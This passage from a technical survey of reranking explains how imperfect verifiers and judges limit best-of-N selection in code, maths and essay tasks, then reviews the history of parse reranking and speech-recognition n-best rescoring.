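Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used the precision ceiling to compare weak and strong generators. They sampled at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and kept those that passed its original tests. They then used a much larger set of tests to check which of the kept programs were correct. For several weaker models, the share that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Selection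 by the original tests therefore cannot raise such a model's accuracy to that of one GPT-4o attempt, however many programs the model writes.

Iyengar, using the same data, found that wrong programs from stronger models pass the original tests more often. The share of wrong programs accepted rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This finding and the seemingly opposite one from Stroebl and colleagues can both be true because the studies use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that are accepted.

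Both results are consistent with the odds formula. Correct programs pass the larger test set, which includes the original tests, so τ = 1. Suppose the weak model solves a problem 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. With the two acceptance rates above, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs and 97% of the strong model's are correct. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes so few that its accepted programs are still more reliable.

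Much of the effect Stroebl and colleagues found came from a subset of problems with poor tests. Average error rates can therefore be misleading, because a selector can be nearly perfect on most questions and useless on the rest.

### Testing the formula with controlled errors

The verdict-flipping experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* sets both error rates exactly, which makes it an unusually clean test. Flipping 10% of a perfect grader's verdicts gives τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The simplest prediction uses the single-sample accuracy, p = 0.209, for every problem.

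| Verdicts flipped | Predicted, equal difficulty | Predicted, varied difficulty | Measured, best of 32 | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 77% | 77.2% | 100% |
| 10% | 70% | 52% | 53.1% | 57% |
| 30% | 38% | 32% | 28.7% | 14% |
| 50% | 21% | 21% | 21.1% | about 0% |

The equal-difficulty prediction is much too high, just as average accuracy overstates coverage. No selector can succeed on the 23% of problems that have no right sample. Spreading all the right answers evenly over the other 77% lowers the prediction with 10% of verdicts flipped from 70% to 59%. The rest of the gap comes from differences among those remaining problems. Extra right answers raise the ceiling much less when right answers are already common, so the average over easy and hard problems is lower than the formula's result for an average problem.

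For the varied-difficulty column, solve rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with the same average and coverage as the real problems. The column's predictions use nothing from the noisy results, yet they come within about three points of them. With 512 problems, chance alone would move each measured figure by around two points. On this evidence, the formula works well once difficulty can vary.

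By the same calculation, selecting with a grader beats the majority vote's 45.5% only if the grader is wrong in fewer than about 15% of its verdicts.

The same noisy verdicts did much less harm as a training reward than they did in selection. With 10% of the verdicts flipped, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement from perfect verdicts, while selection kept 57%. Random flips shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers, but right answers still get a higher reward on average, and training averages over many samples. Selection relies on a few verdicts about one question, so a single false acceptance can decide the result.

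Real selectors make less regular errors than random flips. Iyengar fitted a version of the formula with varying difficulty to 32 samples per problem and used it to predict success at up to 8,192 samples. With a simulated selector, its predictions were off by 1.9 points on average, compared with 7.6 for a power law with no ceiling. When a programming benchmark's public tests served as the selector, the errors were 2.1 and 2.8 points, respectively. Ignoring the ceiling added less error here because those tests accepted few wrong programs.

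### Answers that are better or worse by degrees

Essays, translations and summaries are rarely just right or wrong, so it is more natural to assign each candidate a quality value and measure how much better the selected candidate is than the average one. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) proves a simple result for a selector that returns the candidate it scores highest.

Let q be a candidate's quality minus the average for that prompt, and let σ be its standard deviation. Let z be the selector's score, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ρ be the correlation between the two. If quality and score follow a joint normal distribution, then

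q = ρσz + e

where e is the part of quality that the score does not predict. It has mean zero whatever the scores are. Choosing the highest z therefore does nothing to e on average, and the expected gain over a random pick is

gain = ρ · σ · E[max of N standard normals]

The last factor is the average value of the largest of N random draws. It is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16, 2.07 for 32 and 2.51 for 100. If σ is 10 points on some quality scale, a perfect selector with 16 candidates gains 17.7 points, and a selector with ρ = 0.5 gains 8.8. Under these assumptions, the share of headroom recovered is ρ for any number of candidates.

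With 16 candidates, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the gain from 8.8 to 12.4 points. The original selector would need 100 candidates to achieve a similar gain. Improving the selector helps so much because the gain grows slowly with the number of candidates N, roughly like √(2 ln N).

Reddy and Karmakar derive that, for very large N, a selector with correlation ρ needs about N^(1/ρ²) candidates to match a perfect selector with N. The formula is inaccurate for smaller N. For ρ = 0.5 and N = 16, solving the exact equation gives just under 3,000 candidates, while the formula gives 65,536.

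Animal breeders have long used the same arithmetic. One form of the *breeder's equation* predicts the improvement per generation as the product of selection intensity, the accuracy of the breeder's estimates, and the genetic standard deviation. Personnel psychologists use a related calculation in the Taylor–Russell tables (1939), which give the share of hired applicants who will turn out to be suitable. The tables show that a moderately informative test can be very useful when the employer can turn most people away. If half the applicants are suitable and a test has a correlation of 0.5 with performance, hiring the top tenth by test score gives a group that is about 84% suitable.

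The formula makes three assumptions that can fail. It treats the candidates as independent draws for one prompt. It assumes that scores are normally distributed, which determines how far the top score stands above the rest. It also assumes that expected quality rises linearly with score, even among the highest scores. This last assumption matters most when N is large, because selection then depends entirely on those scores.

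Reddy and Karmakar tested the formula outside these assumptions, and it predicted poorly. It overestimated a selector with ρ of about 0.5 in an artificial programming task, which achieved only 32% of a perfect selector's quality with 4,096 candidates. It underestimated language-model judges of real programs, which reached 74% with 32 candidates despite a ρ of only 0.12. That 74% partly reflects how good many of the programs already were, because the measure divides the quality of the chosen program by that of the best available one without subtracting what a random pick would get.

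One proposed fix is to use rank correlation. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing their scale doesn't affect the choices, but it can greatly change the ordinary correlation. On 21 programming problems, predictions based on rank correlation had a median error of about 4 points, compared with 79 for ordinary correlation. In the artificial task, the rank-based predictions were still off by about 14 points because the selector made systematic mistakes at the top of its ranking. The simple formula is best used as a guide to which improvements matter, and the actual gain is best measured on real lists.

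### Why the correlation has to come from within each prompt

Researchers often check a selector by correlating its scores with answer quality across many pooled prompts. A selector that is useless for reranking can do well on this check, because some prompts are easy and get only good answers, while others get only bad ones. Giving higher scores to answers to easy prompts can produce a high correlation, even if the scores don't identify the best answer to any given prompt.

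For the GPT-5 judge described earlier, Landesberg found a correlation of 0.47 over all prompts together but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in quality and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. Since the two kinds of covariance add up, the overall correlation splits as follows:

0.47 = r_between · √(0.81 × 0.74) + 0.27 · √(0.19 × 0.26)

The second term is only about 0.06. Nearly seven eighths of the correlation a researcher would have reported came from telling prompts apart, which has no effect on selection.

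A judge that knew the average quality for each prompt and gave that number to all four candidates would recover none of the headroom. Yet in Landesberg's data its scores would have a correlation of 0.90 with quality, far higher than GPT-5's.

The standard deviation σ also has to describe variation within a prompt. Only 19% of the variance in quality was within prompts, so the right σ is less than half the overall one. With both pooled figures, the formula predicts about four times the gain it predicts with the within-prompt figures.

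Even with the right correlation, the formula predicts that GPT-5 would recover 27% of the headroom, while the actual figure was 21%. GPT-5's many tied scores probably explain some of the difference, because they keep the highest of four scores closer to the average than the normal distribution implies.

The same mistake occurs with right-or-wrong answers. A common measure is the chance that a random correct candidate scores higher than a random wrong one. For a checker of software repairs, Iyengar found that this chance was 0.79 when the two candidates could come from different issues and 0.75 when they had to come from the same one. The checker gave higher scores on issues that were easier for the repair system, which raised the first figure but didn't help it choose between candidates for the same issue.

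### An upper limit for any selector

The two models so far assume particular kinds of errors. Russo and Zou (2015) give a more general limit from statistics. Their paper, *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, considers researchers who run many analyses and report the most striking result. Selecting results this way makes the reported number too high on average, and the paper bounds this bias by how much information the choice carries about the noise in the results.

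For reranking, the candidates' qualities take the place of the analyses' results, and the bias becomes the gain. The bound is

gain ≤ σ√(2I)

where I is the mutual information between the index of the chosen candidate and the true qualities of all the candidates. It measures how much the qualities determine the choice, in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms (one bit is 0.69 nats). A selector that ignores quality has I = 0 and gains nothing. A perfect selector among N candidates has I = ln N, if the candidates are equally likely to be best and there are no ties.

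The bound holds for any selection method, even if the candidates are dependent. It requires each candidate's quality to be *σ-sub-Gaussian* about its mean, which roughly means that extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If quality is bounded, σ can be half the width of its range. The bound measures the gain over a random pick only if all candidates have the same expected quality, as samples from one generator do. A ranked list from a search procedure does not meet this condition, because its first entry is better on average than its last.

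With σ = 10 points, a choice that carries one bit of information about quality can gain at most 11.8 points, even from a million candidates. A longer list therefore helps only if the selector's choice also carries more information. By the same bound, the earlier selector that gained 8.8 points from 16 candidates must have made choices carrying at least 0.56 bits, compared with the four bits needed to identify the best candidate every time.

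The bound is often loose. For a perfect selector with 16 candidates, it allows a gain of 23.5 points, while the true gain is 17.7. It limits losses as well as gains, since a selector that always picks the worst candidate uses as much information as one that always picks the best.

Russo and Zou also consider a selector that can identify the best few candidates but not rank them. If it narrows 16 candidates to the best four and then picks one at random, its choice carries two bits of information. With normally distributed quality and σ = 10, it gains 12.0 points, two thirds of what a perfect selector would gain. So a selector can recover much of the headroom by reliably rejecting the worse candidates, even if it can't rank the rest.

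### Can enough candidates remove all errors?

The precision ceiling suggests that an imperfect selector will always make some mistakes, however many candidates it ranks. Farinhas, Li and Martins (2024), in *Reranking Laws for Language Generation*, prove that its errors can vanish under other assumptions. They treat the generator as a noisy communication channel that sends the same message many times, and the selector as the receiver that recovers it.

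Let ε be the chance that a candidate is unacceptable. Suppose the N candidates have a true order, with all the acceptable ones ahead of the unacceptable ones. The selector picks the jth best candidate with probability η_j. If K candidates are unacceptable, it fails when it picks one of the last K. The result therefore depends on how η changes as N grows.

One possibility is the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings. It makes a ranking less likely the further it is from the true one, counted in swaps of neighbouring items. The probability of a ranking is proportional to exp(−λd), where d is the number of swaps and λ measures skill. It follows that η_j is proportional to e^(−λ(j−1)), and the chance of returning an unacceptable answer is

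([e^(−λ)(1 − ε) + ε]^N − e^(−λN)) / (1 − e^(−λN))

For any λ above zero this falls to zero exponentially fast, so the slightest skill is enough if the generator can produce enough candidates.

Farinhas and colleagues then give a counterexample showing that being better than chance is not enough in general. If η_j is proportional to N − j + 1, the best candidate is N times as likely to be chosen as the worst, but the error stops falling at ε². In a long list, this selector behaves as if it picked two candidates at random and returned the better one, so it fails when both are unacceptable, which happens with probability ε².

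The next table uses ε = 0.7, which matches the earlier example with p = 0.3. Its last row uses the settings that Farinhas and colleagues fitted to a real selector for code.

| Selector | Error, 10 candidates | Error, 100 candidates | Error in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject (τ = 0.9, f = 0.2) | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Mallows (e^(−λ) = 0.9) | 60% | 5% | 0% |
| Counterexample | 53% | 49% | 49% |
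| Fitted to code selection | 25% | 21% | 0%, but only at impossible N |

These results are consistent because the models make different assumptions about how errors change as the list grows. In a list of 100, the accept-or-reject selector lets through about 27 right candidates and 14 wrong ones. In a list of 1,000, it lets through about 270 and 140, so its chance of picking a wrong one stays the same. The Mallows selector picks about the tenth best candidate on average, whether the list has 100 entries or 1,000. In the longer list, the tenth best is in the top 1%, far from the unacceptable candidates. The Mallows model therefore assumes that the selector makes finer distinctions as the list grows.

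That assumption is strange for a selector that scores each candidate separately, because its score for one candidate is no more accurate when 900 others are present. A selector that compares candidates could get useful information from a longer list, as a majority vote does, but the vote converges on the generator's most common answer, which may be wrong.

To fit real data, Farinhas and colleagues use a wider family of selectors, called Zipf–Mandelbrot models, that pick low-ranked candidates more often. Setting the extra parameter γ to 1 gives the Mallows model, and lowering it makes bad picks more common. They prove that the error still reaches zero for any γ below 1, but give no rate. They also let questions differ in difficulty, which slows the fall in error to a power law like the one described earlier, even with a perfect selector.

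They tested the laws on 400 small Python problems, with 200 programs for each from DeepSeek-Coder 7B, and selected programs by a vote over their outputs on one test input. They also took 50 translations of each of about 3,000 medical sentences and selected with two standard methods, a model that estimates translation quality and a method that picks the translation most similar to the rest. They fitted the curves on one part of the data and tested them on the other. The fits were reasonable but not exact, with γ at 0.001 for code, 0.001 for the quality model and 0.18 for similarity. The similarity method had the lowest error, but it used the same automatic metric that decided whether a translation was acceptable, which probably makes it look better than it is.

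All three values are far from the Mallows model. With γ = 0.001, the chance of picking a candidate from a long list depends almost entirely on its relative position, such as being in the top third. The error on a given question therefore levels off at any N that a computer could reach, even though its mathematical limit is zero. With the settings fitted to code, the error would be about 21% for both 200 and 20,000 candidates if 30% of programs were acceptable. In practice, then, the fitted law agrees with the precision ceiling.

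### When a second opinion helps

Running a selector several times, or using several selectors, and taking the majority verdict can reduce mistakes. With independent errors, a majority of nine verdicts for the selector with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.2 would accept 99.9% of right candidates and only 2% of wrong ones. The precision ceiling at p = 0.3 would rise from 66% to 96%.

A judge's errors are usually not independent, because a persuasive wrong answer tends to fool the judge every time. Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own probability of being accepted in each verdict. A majority vote moves probabilities above one half towards one and those below one half towards zero. Voting therefore helps with wrong answers that the judge accepts less than half the time, but makes things worse with those it accepts more than half the time.

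The odds form of the ceiling gives the exact condition for voting to raise it. Let T_k and F_k be the rates at which a majority of k verdicts accepts right and wrong candidates, respectively. The ceiling rises only if T_k/T_1 is greater than F_k/F_1, so voting must multiply the true acceptance rate by a larger factor than the false acceptance rate.

In an example of Iyengar's, 60% of wrong answers are each accepted by three quarters of verdicts, and the rest by one in twenty. A single verdict accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while a majority vote over very many verdicts accepts 60%. If judges always accept 90% of right answers and never accept the other 10%, voting doesn't change the share of right answers accepted, and the ceiling at p = 0.4 falls from 56% to 50%. But if each right answer is accepted by 60% of verdicts, a large vote accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from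 46% to 53%, even though the vote accepts more wrong answers than a single verdict does.

Iyengar checked the condition on verdicts from eight language-model judges, drawing a judge at random for each verdict. On MATH-500, going from one verdict to nine raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a larger proportional increase. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes could not get them rejected. The eight extra verdicts per candidate changed the success rate by only −0.3 to +0.1 points.

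On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same judges made less uniform mistakes. Nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 with 64. A forecast that applied the judges' average error rates to every question had predicted a gain of 10 points with 64 candidates, but it did not account for how those rates varied with the difficulty of the question. Anyone deciding whether to use more verdicts should therefore test them on labelled questions from the same task.

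A similar rule applies to graded scores. Suppose a judge scores each candidate k times and the system averages the scores. If any two scores of the same candidate have a within-prompt correlation of r, the correlation between the average and true quality is

ρ_k = ρ / √((1 + (k − 1)r)/k)

With ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.3, averaging five scores raises the correlation to 0.75 and increases the gain in the earlier 16-candidate example from 8.8 to 13.3 points. With r = 0.8, the correlation rises only to 0.55 and the gain to 9.6 points. Averaging reduces the error that varies between scores, but not any bias they all share. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that repeated evaluation, a finer scoring scale and splitting the judgement into separate criteria each improved selection among long attempts at tasks such as coding and robotics. Unlike repetition alone, separate criteria may make a judge less likely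 to repeat the same mistake, because it looks for different faults each time.

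## What did reranking achieve in parsing?

A parser produces a tree showing which words of a sentence form phrases and how the phrases nest. The F-score is the F1 measure described earlier, 2PR/(P + R), applied to phrases. Precision P is the share of the parser's phrases that match a hand-made tree, and recall R is the share of that tree's phrases that the parser finds.

Researchers tested reranked parsers on the same data for about two decades, so the results are unusually easy to compare. The Penn Treebank contains Wall Street Journal articles with hand-made trees. Most systems learned from about 40,000 of its sentences, and the standard test set was another 2,416. The selector was usually a feature-based reranker, which might have a million weights but was weak in the sense that it could not parse a sentence on its own.

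### Why add a second stage?

In "I saw him with a mirror", the phrase "with a mirror" can belong to "saw" or to "him". Longer sentences contain more such choices, so the number of possible trees usually grows exponentially with sentence length. Many parsers therefore use *dynamic programming*. For each stretch of words and each type of phrase, they keep the best-scoring analysis and discard the rest. This is safe only if the details inside a stretch don't affect the score of anything outside it, so the parser's score has to depend on small, local pieces of the tree.

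Collins and Koo's *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing* illustrates the difficulty with a simpler program that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Almost every sentence has a verb. To use that fact during the search, the program has to track whether it has labeled a word as a verb yet, which doubles the number of states it must consider. A selector only has to check the finished sequence for a verb.

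*A Linear Observed Time Statistical Parser Based on Maximum Entropy Models* (Ratnaparkhi, 1997) measured how much a second stage could improve a parser's results. The parser alone had about 87% precision and 86% recall. A perfect selector choosing among its 20 highest-scoring trees would have reached about 93% on both and raised the share of sentences with an exactly right tree from about 30% to 53%.

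Collins built a reranker for a different parser in 2000. It added about 500,000 features to the parser's own score and raised the F-score from 88.2 to 89.75, which removed 13% of the error. To get several trees per sentence, Collins had to switch off the parser's dynamic programming and use a narrower search. *Forest Reranking* (Huang, 2008) reports that 41% of the correct trees were missing from the resulting lists.

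### How a parse reranker works

Charniak and Johnson (2005) built the best-known system of this kind on Charniak's parser and described it in *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*. The parser's first pass uses a simple grammar to rule out phrases with very low probability, and its second applies the full model to what remains. Charniak and Johnson changed the second pass to keep the 50 best analyses at each point instead of one, which took only two or three times as long as finding a single tree.

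The reranker then describes each tree y by 1,148,697 numbers, called features. The first, f₁(y), is the logarithm of the probability that the parser gave the tree. The others count how often particular configurations occur in the tree. One counts phrases headed by "eat" that contain a phrase headed by "pizza". Others record whether the two sides of an "and" have the same structure, or how long a phrase is and whether it ends the sentence. Charniak and Johnson kept only features that varied among the candidate trees of at least five training sentences.

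The score is a weighted sum,

v(y) = θ₁f₁(y) + θ₂f₂(y) + … + θ_m f_m(y)

and the system returns the tree with the highest score. Suppose θ₁ = 1 and two trees have log probabilities of −50 and −51, so the parser considers the first about 2.7 times as likely. If the second tree contains one extra configuration with a weight of 1.3, its score is −49.7 and it wins.

A parser does much better on sentences it was trained on, so a reranker whose weights were learned from candidate lists for those sentences would rely too heavily on the parser. Charniak and Johnson therefore split the training sentences into 20 parts and parsed each part with a parser trained on the other 19. The correct tree was often missing from the list, so they trained the reranker to pick the candidate with the highest F-score.

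They used a *maximum-entropy* model, which turns the scores into probabilities within each list:

P(y) = exp v(y) / Σ exp v(y′)

The sum runs over all the trees y′ in the list. Training maximises the sum, over all sentences, of the logarithm of the probability given to the best tree, or to all the best trees together if several tie. A penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights discourages extreme values. Apart from the effect of that penalty, a configuration's weight goes up if the best trees contain it more often than the average for the list, with each tree weighted by its current probability under the model, and goes down if they contain it less often.

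A feature with the same value for every tree in a list cancels out of these probabilities, and a sentence with only one candidate contributes nothing to training. The reranker therefore learns only from differences among candidates for the same input.

Other methods also train the weights to rank the best tree first. Collins and Koo used *boosting*, which adjusts one feature's weight at a time. For every candidate that is not the best in its list, their loss includes a term exp(−(best tree's score − candidate's score)), weighted by how much less accurate the candidate is than the best tree. Each step changes the weight that reduces the total loss most. After about 90,000 steps, only 11,673 features had nonzero weights. Huang used the *perceptron*, which is simpler. When the current weights θ pick the wrong tree ŷ instead of the best tree y⁺, the perceptron changes them to θ + f(y⁺) − f(ŷ).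 The final model uses the average of the weights from all steps.

The choice of method made little difference to the score. Johnson (2005), in *Features of Statistical Parsers*, compared several methods on a small set of held-out sentences. A maximum-entropy model with 670,688 features scored 90.4 and took about a day to train, while a perceptron scored 90.3 and took about two minutes. A version of the maximum-entropy model that kept only 14,549 features scored 90.2.

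### About a quarter of the headroom

Charniak and Johnson also reported oracle scores for lists of different lengths.

| Trees in the list | Oracle F-score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7 |
| 2 | 91.4 |
| 10 | 94.8 |
| 25 | 96.0 |
| 50 | 96.8 |

The reranker chose among 50 trees per sentence and raised the parser's score from 89.7 to 91.0. A perfect selector would have reached 96.8, so the reranker achieved about 18% of the possible gain. A later version with some bugs fixed reached 91.4, or 24% of the possible gain. A perfect selector could have reached 91.4 by choosing between only the parser's top two trees.

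The reranker replaced the parser's first choice less often than it should have. Johnson found that the parser's first choice was the best tree in the list for 41% of sentences, while the reranker returned that first choice for 58%. So for at least 17% of sentences, it kept the parser's tree when the list contained a better one.

Some of the remaining headroom was probably out of reach for any selector. Human annotators disagree about some trees, and Charniak and Johnson suggest 97 as a reasonable guess at the highest score a parser could reach. The oracle's 96.8 is almost at that limit, but the oracle chooses parses by comparing them with the hand-made tree. It therefore gets credit for matching arbitrary decisions by the annotators, which a selector without that tree cannot predict. Nobody knows how many of the 7.1 points this accounts for.

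### Longer lists and packed forests

Fifty trees give a selector few real choices. Huang points out that they typically combine only five or six two-way ambiguities, since five produce 32 trees and six produce 64. Most of the list repeats the same phrases in different combinations, and an error outside those few choices appears in every tree.

In Huang's experiments, doubling the list from 50 to 100 trees raised the oracle score by 0.5 points but the reranked score by only 0.06. It also increased the time needed to extract the features from 19 hours to 44.

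Huang instead reranked a *packed forest*, which stores each possible phrase once and records how phrases can combine. The two readings of "I saw him with a mirror" share almost all their parts, so a forest needs little more space for both than for one. A forest can hold exponentially many trees, yet Huang's forests took about an eighth of the space of the 50-tree lists.

Such a forest contains too many trees to score separately. Huang's system works upwards from small phrases to the whole sentence and keeps the 15 best analyses of each phrase. It computes each feature as soon as the relevant part of the tree exists, so a feature linking two neighbouring words affects the scores from the first phrase that contains both. The baseline parser for all the results below scored 89.72 without reranking.

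| What the selector receives | Oracle | Reranked score | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 trees | 96.7 | 91.43 | 24% |
| 100 trees | 97.2 | 91.49 | 24% |
| Packed forest | 97.8 | 91.69 | 24% |

Reranking recovered almost the same share each time. The simple formula for graded quality also predicts a constant share, but this may be a coincidence, because a parser's trees are ranked and overlap, which violates the formula's assumptions. Better selection would have helped much more than more candidates. At 50 trees, raising the share from 24% to 30% would have added 0.4 points, more than the forest added.

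With only local features, the kind dynamic programming can handle, the forest scored 91.25 and the 50-tree list 91.28, so the extra trees alone did not raise the score. The forest scored higher than the list only with features that span larger parts of the tree, which could now influence the search before it discarded good analyses. This method no longer selects from a finished list, and Huang described it in a talk on the work as closer to traditional parsing than to reranking.

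### What the parser's score already contains

A selector can improve on the parser's top choice only by using information that the parser does not use, or by making better use of information that the parser already has. If the parser's probabilities were exactly right, given everything that the parser and the selector can observe, its top tree would be the one most likely to be correct, and choosing another could only lower the expected number of exactly correct trees.

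In *Probabilistic parsing with a wide variety of features*, Johnson (2004) tested these possibilities on about 3,700 development sentences, using lists from Collins's parser that averaged 36 trees each.

| How the system chooses | F-score | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Parser's first choice | 88.2 | 0% |
| Parser's probability, plus 9,717 local features of a kind it already uses | 88.6 | 6% |
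| Parser's probability, plus a wide range of new features | 90.4 | 31% |
| Perfect selector | 95.3 | 100% |

Giving new weights to old information added 0.4 points, so the parser had not used that information perfectly. The other 1.8 points came with the new features. English trees tend to branch to the right, with later phrases nested inside earlier ones, and one new feature measures this by counting the phrases on the path to the last word. Adding that feature alone to the parser's probability raised the score to 88.4. The gain was half as large as that from all 9,717 old features together, although Johnson called it only "probably significant".

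A parser can also use much of this information without a reranker. Collins and Koo note that Charniak's 2000 parser had gained about as much as their reranker by including many similar features in its own model. Its F-score was about 89.5, compared with 89.75 for Collins's parser with reranking. The reranker's main advantage was that an engineer could add a feature without redesigning the parser.

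Charniak and Johnson's results fit the same explanation. Their reranker, trained separately on each parser's lists, raised Collins's parser from 88.2 to 90.4 and Charniak's from 89.7 to 91.0. Charniak's parser already used more information, and it gained less. The headroom was about seven points in both cases, though the figure for Collins's lists comes from the development sentences. However, Charniak and Johnson had designed their features by experimenting on Collins's lists, so Collins's parser may have gained more because the features suited its mistakes better.

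### Moving the selector to another parser

Johnson and Ural (2010), in *Reranking the Berkeley and Brown Parsers*, examined whether a reranker's features suit one parser better than another. The Brown parser is Charniak's. The Berkeley parser learns its own fine-grained phrase categories instead of using distinctions its designers chose. Johnson and Ural trained new weights for the features distributed with the Brown reranker, using lists from the Berkeley parser, the Brown parser and both together.

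On a held-out set, the reranked scores were 91.6 for Berkeley, 91.8 for Brown and 91.8 for the combined lists. Johnson and Ural report no overall improvement from using the Berkeley lists, either alone or together with the Brown ones, even though combining them added a second good parser and up to twice as many candidates. They do not give the Berkeley parser's score before reranking, so the features may still have helped it.

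They then built a set of 4.3 million features, about three times as many as before, including some meant to capture what the Berkeley parser might miss. With these features, the scores became 91.7, 91.6 and 91.9. On the standard test, the larger feature set with the combined lists scored 91.49, about 0.1 points above the old reranker on Brown's lists alone.

A parser's log probabilities are useful for ranking its own trees, but in a combined list the two parsers' probabilities may be on different scales. When Johnson and Ural removed groups of features one at a time, those describing the main word of each phrase mattered much more for the combined lists than for either parser's own list. They suggest that each parser's probabilities are consistent among its own trees but need recalibrating when a selector compares trees from both.

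Earlier work had more success choosing between parsers. Henderson and Brill (1999), in *Exploiting Diversity in Natural Language Processing*, took one tree per sentence from each of three parsers, by Collins, Charniak and Ratnaparkhi. On 1,699 test sentences, the best parser scored 89.7, and an oracle that always picked the best of the three trees would have scored 93.8. Henderson (1999), in *Exploiting Diversity for Natural Language Parsing*, found that each parser's output was closer to the hand-made trees than to either other parser's output, which suggests that the parsers made different mistakes.

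One of Henderson and Brill's selectors needed no training. It picked the tree that shared the most phrases with the other two, and scored 90.4. Another used labelled sentences to estimate how reliable each parser was, then chose the tree whose phrases were most probable given what all three parsers had proposed. It scored 90.7, recovering 26% of the headroom. This selector contained almost no information about grammar, but it used the other parsers' output, which the best parser's own score could not reflect.

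Henderson and Brill also trained their systems to choose when to follow one parser over the other two, based on the type of phrase and its context. This did not help because, apart from a few rare types, a phrase that only one parser proposed was wrong more often than not, so following the majority was the better choice.

Their best system scored 91.25 by keeping every phrase that at least two of the three parsers had proposed. The resulting tree could differ from all three originals, so the 93.8 limit on selection did not apply.

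### Reranking or combining two models?

By 2016, researchers were using neural networks to rescore parsers' lists of candidate parses, often with large gains. The usual explanation was that the scoring model was the better parser but was too hard to search directly, so it needed another parser to supply candidates. In *Improving Neural Parsing by Disentangling Model Combination and Reranking Effects* (2017), Fried, Stern and Klein tested this explanation by developing a way to search the scoring models directly.

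If the usual explanation is right, a scoring model should do at least as well when it can also choose trees from its own search. Fried and colleagues describe another possibility, which they call *model combination*. The two models may make different mistakes, so a tree that both score highly is more likely to be right than the top choice of either alone. Reranking a list combines the models implicitly, because the scoring model can only choose trees that the base parser already scored well.

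They tried each model both as a source of candidates and as a selector. The scoring model was a *recurrent neural network grammar*, which assigns a probability to a sentence and its tree together. The table gives F-scores on development sentences.

| Candidates from | Base parser selects | Scoring model selects | Weighted sum of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base parser | 92.22 | 93.45 | 93.87 |
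| Scoring model | 90.24 | 89.55 | 90.53 |
| Both | 92.22 | 92.78 | 93.92 |

On its own, the scoring model was 2.7 points worse than the base parser. But using it to choose from the base parser's list of candidate parses improved on the base parser's score by 1.2 points, about a fifth of the gain possible up to the oracle score of 98.2.

The scoring model's low score of 89.55 was partly due to the search, since wider searches were still improving it. But when Fried and colleagues added the scoring model's own trees to the base parser's list, the score fell from 93.45 to 92.78. Poor search does not explain this drop, which occurred because the scoring model ranked some of its own trees above better ones from the base parser. The original list had prevented these mistakes by leaving those trees out.

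Adding the two models' log probabilities, with a weight tuned on the development sentences, worked better than using the scoring model alone. The advantage held on the standard test, where the base parser scored 91.51, the scoring model alone 92.73 and the weighted sum 93.27. Charniak and Johnson had combined scores this way from the start, with the parser's log probability as their first feature, which Johnson later called the most useful.

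Fried and colleagues also tested a second scoring model, a neural language model that treats a tree as a sequence of symbols. It had originally reranked 50-tree lists from Charniak's parser, scoring 92.79 on the development sentences, where the lists had an oracle score of 95.9. On the newer base parser's lists, which had an oracle score of 98.2, it scored 93.66. A reranked score is therefore weak evidence of a selector's quality unless one also knows which lists it reranked.

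On its own, this scoring model was about as good as the base parser, at 92.20. Adding its own trees to the list lowered the result only slightly, to 93.47. Fried and colleagues conclude that the scoring model's success came more from being a good parser itself, while the recurrent grammar's came more from model combination.

Neural parsers eventually replaced most of the hand-designed features with learned representations of the words and the partly built tree. Fried and colleagues cite two neural parsers from 2016 and 2017 that scored 91.7 on the standard test without any reranking, the same as Huang's forest system. In their own tests, a different kind of selector, the neural language model, raised one neural parser's score from 91.5 to 93.3 just by choosing from its list.

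## What did reranking achieve in speech recognition?

A parser and its reranker use the same sentence as input, but most rerankers for speech use only the candidate transcripts, not the recording. They often have better information about language than the recogniser does, such as which words tend to occur together over long stretches, but they can't check the transcripts against what the speaker said.

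### Word errors, lists and lattices

*Word error rate* is the usual measure of a transcript's quality. It is the smallest number of word replacements, deletions and insertions needed to correct the transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Lower is better, so the headroom here is the baseline's error rate minus the oracle's.

*The N-Best Algorithm* (Chow and Schwartz, 1989) includes an n-best list for the spoken command "Set chart switch resolution to high". The top candidate, "Set charts which resolution to five", gets three of the six words wrong. The correct sentence came fifth out of eight. Most of the candidates combine "charts which" or "chart switch" in the middle with "five", "high" or "on" at the end.

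A recogniser can also output a *lattice*, a network in which each link is a word and each path from start to end is a possible transcript. Like a packed forest in parsing, a lattice stores shared parts only once. It can therefore include many more hypotheses than a list, as *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025) points out. The drawback, as in parsing, is that a selector can search a lattice efficiently only if it scores a few neighbouring words at a time, while on a list it can judge each sentence as a whole.

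### A cheap first pass and a costly second one

Chow and Schwartz proposed first producing N whole sentences with the information that was most powerful and took the least computation, then judging only those sentences with the remaining information. They wanted to avoid applying all the available information, including grammar and meaning, each time the recogniser considered a next word, because agreement between distant words makes that search very large. *The N-best algorithms* (Schwartz and Chow, 1990) describes a search that is guaranteed to find the N most likely sentences within its beam, with computation that grows more slowly than N.

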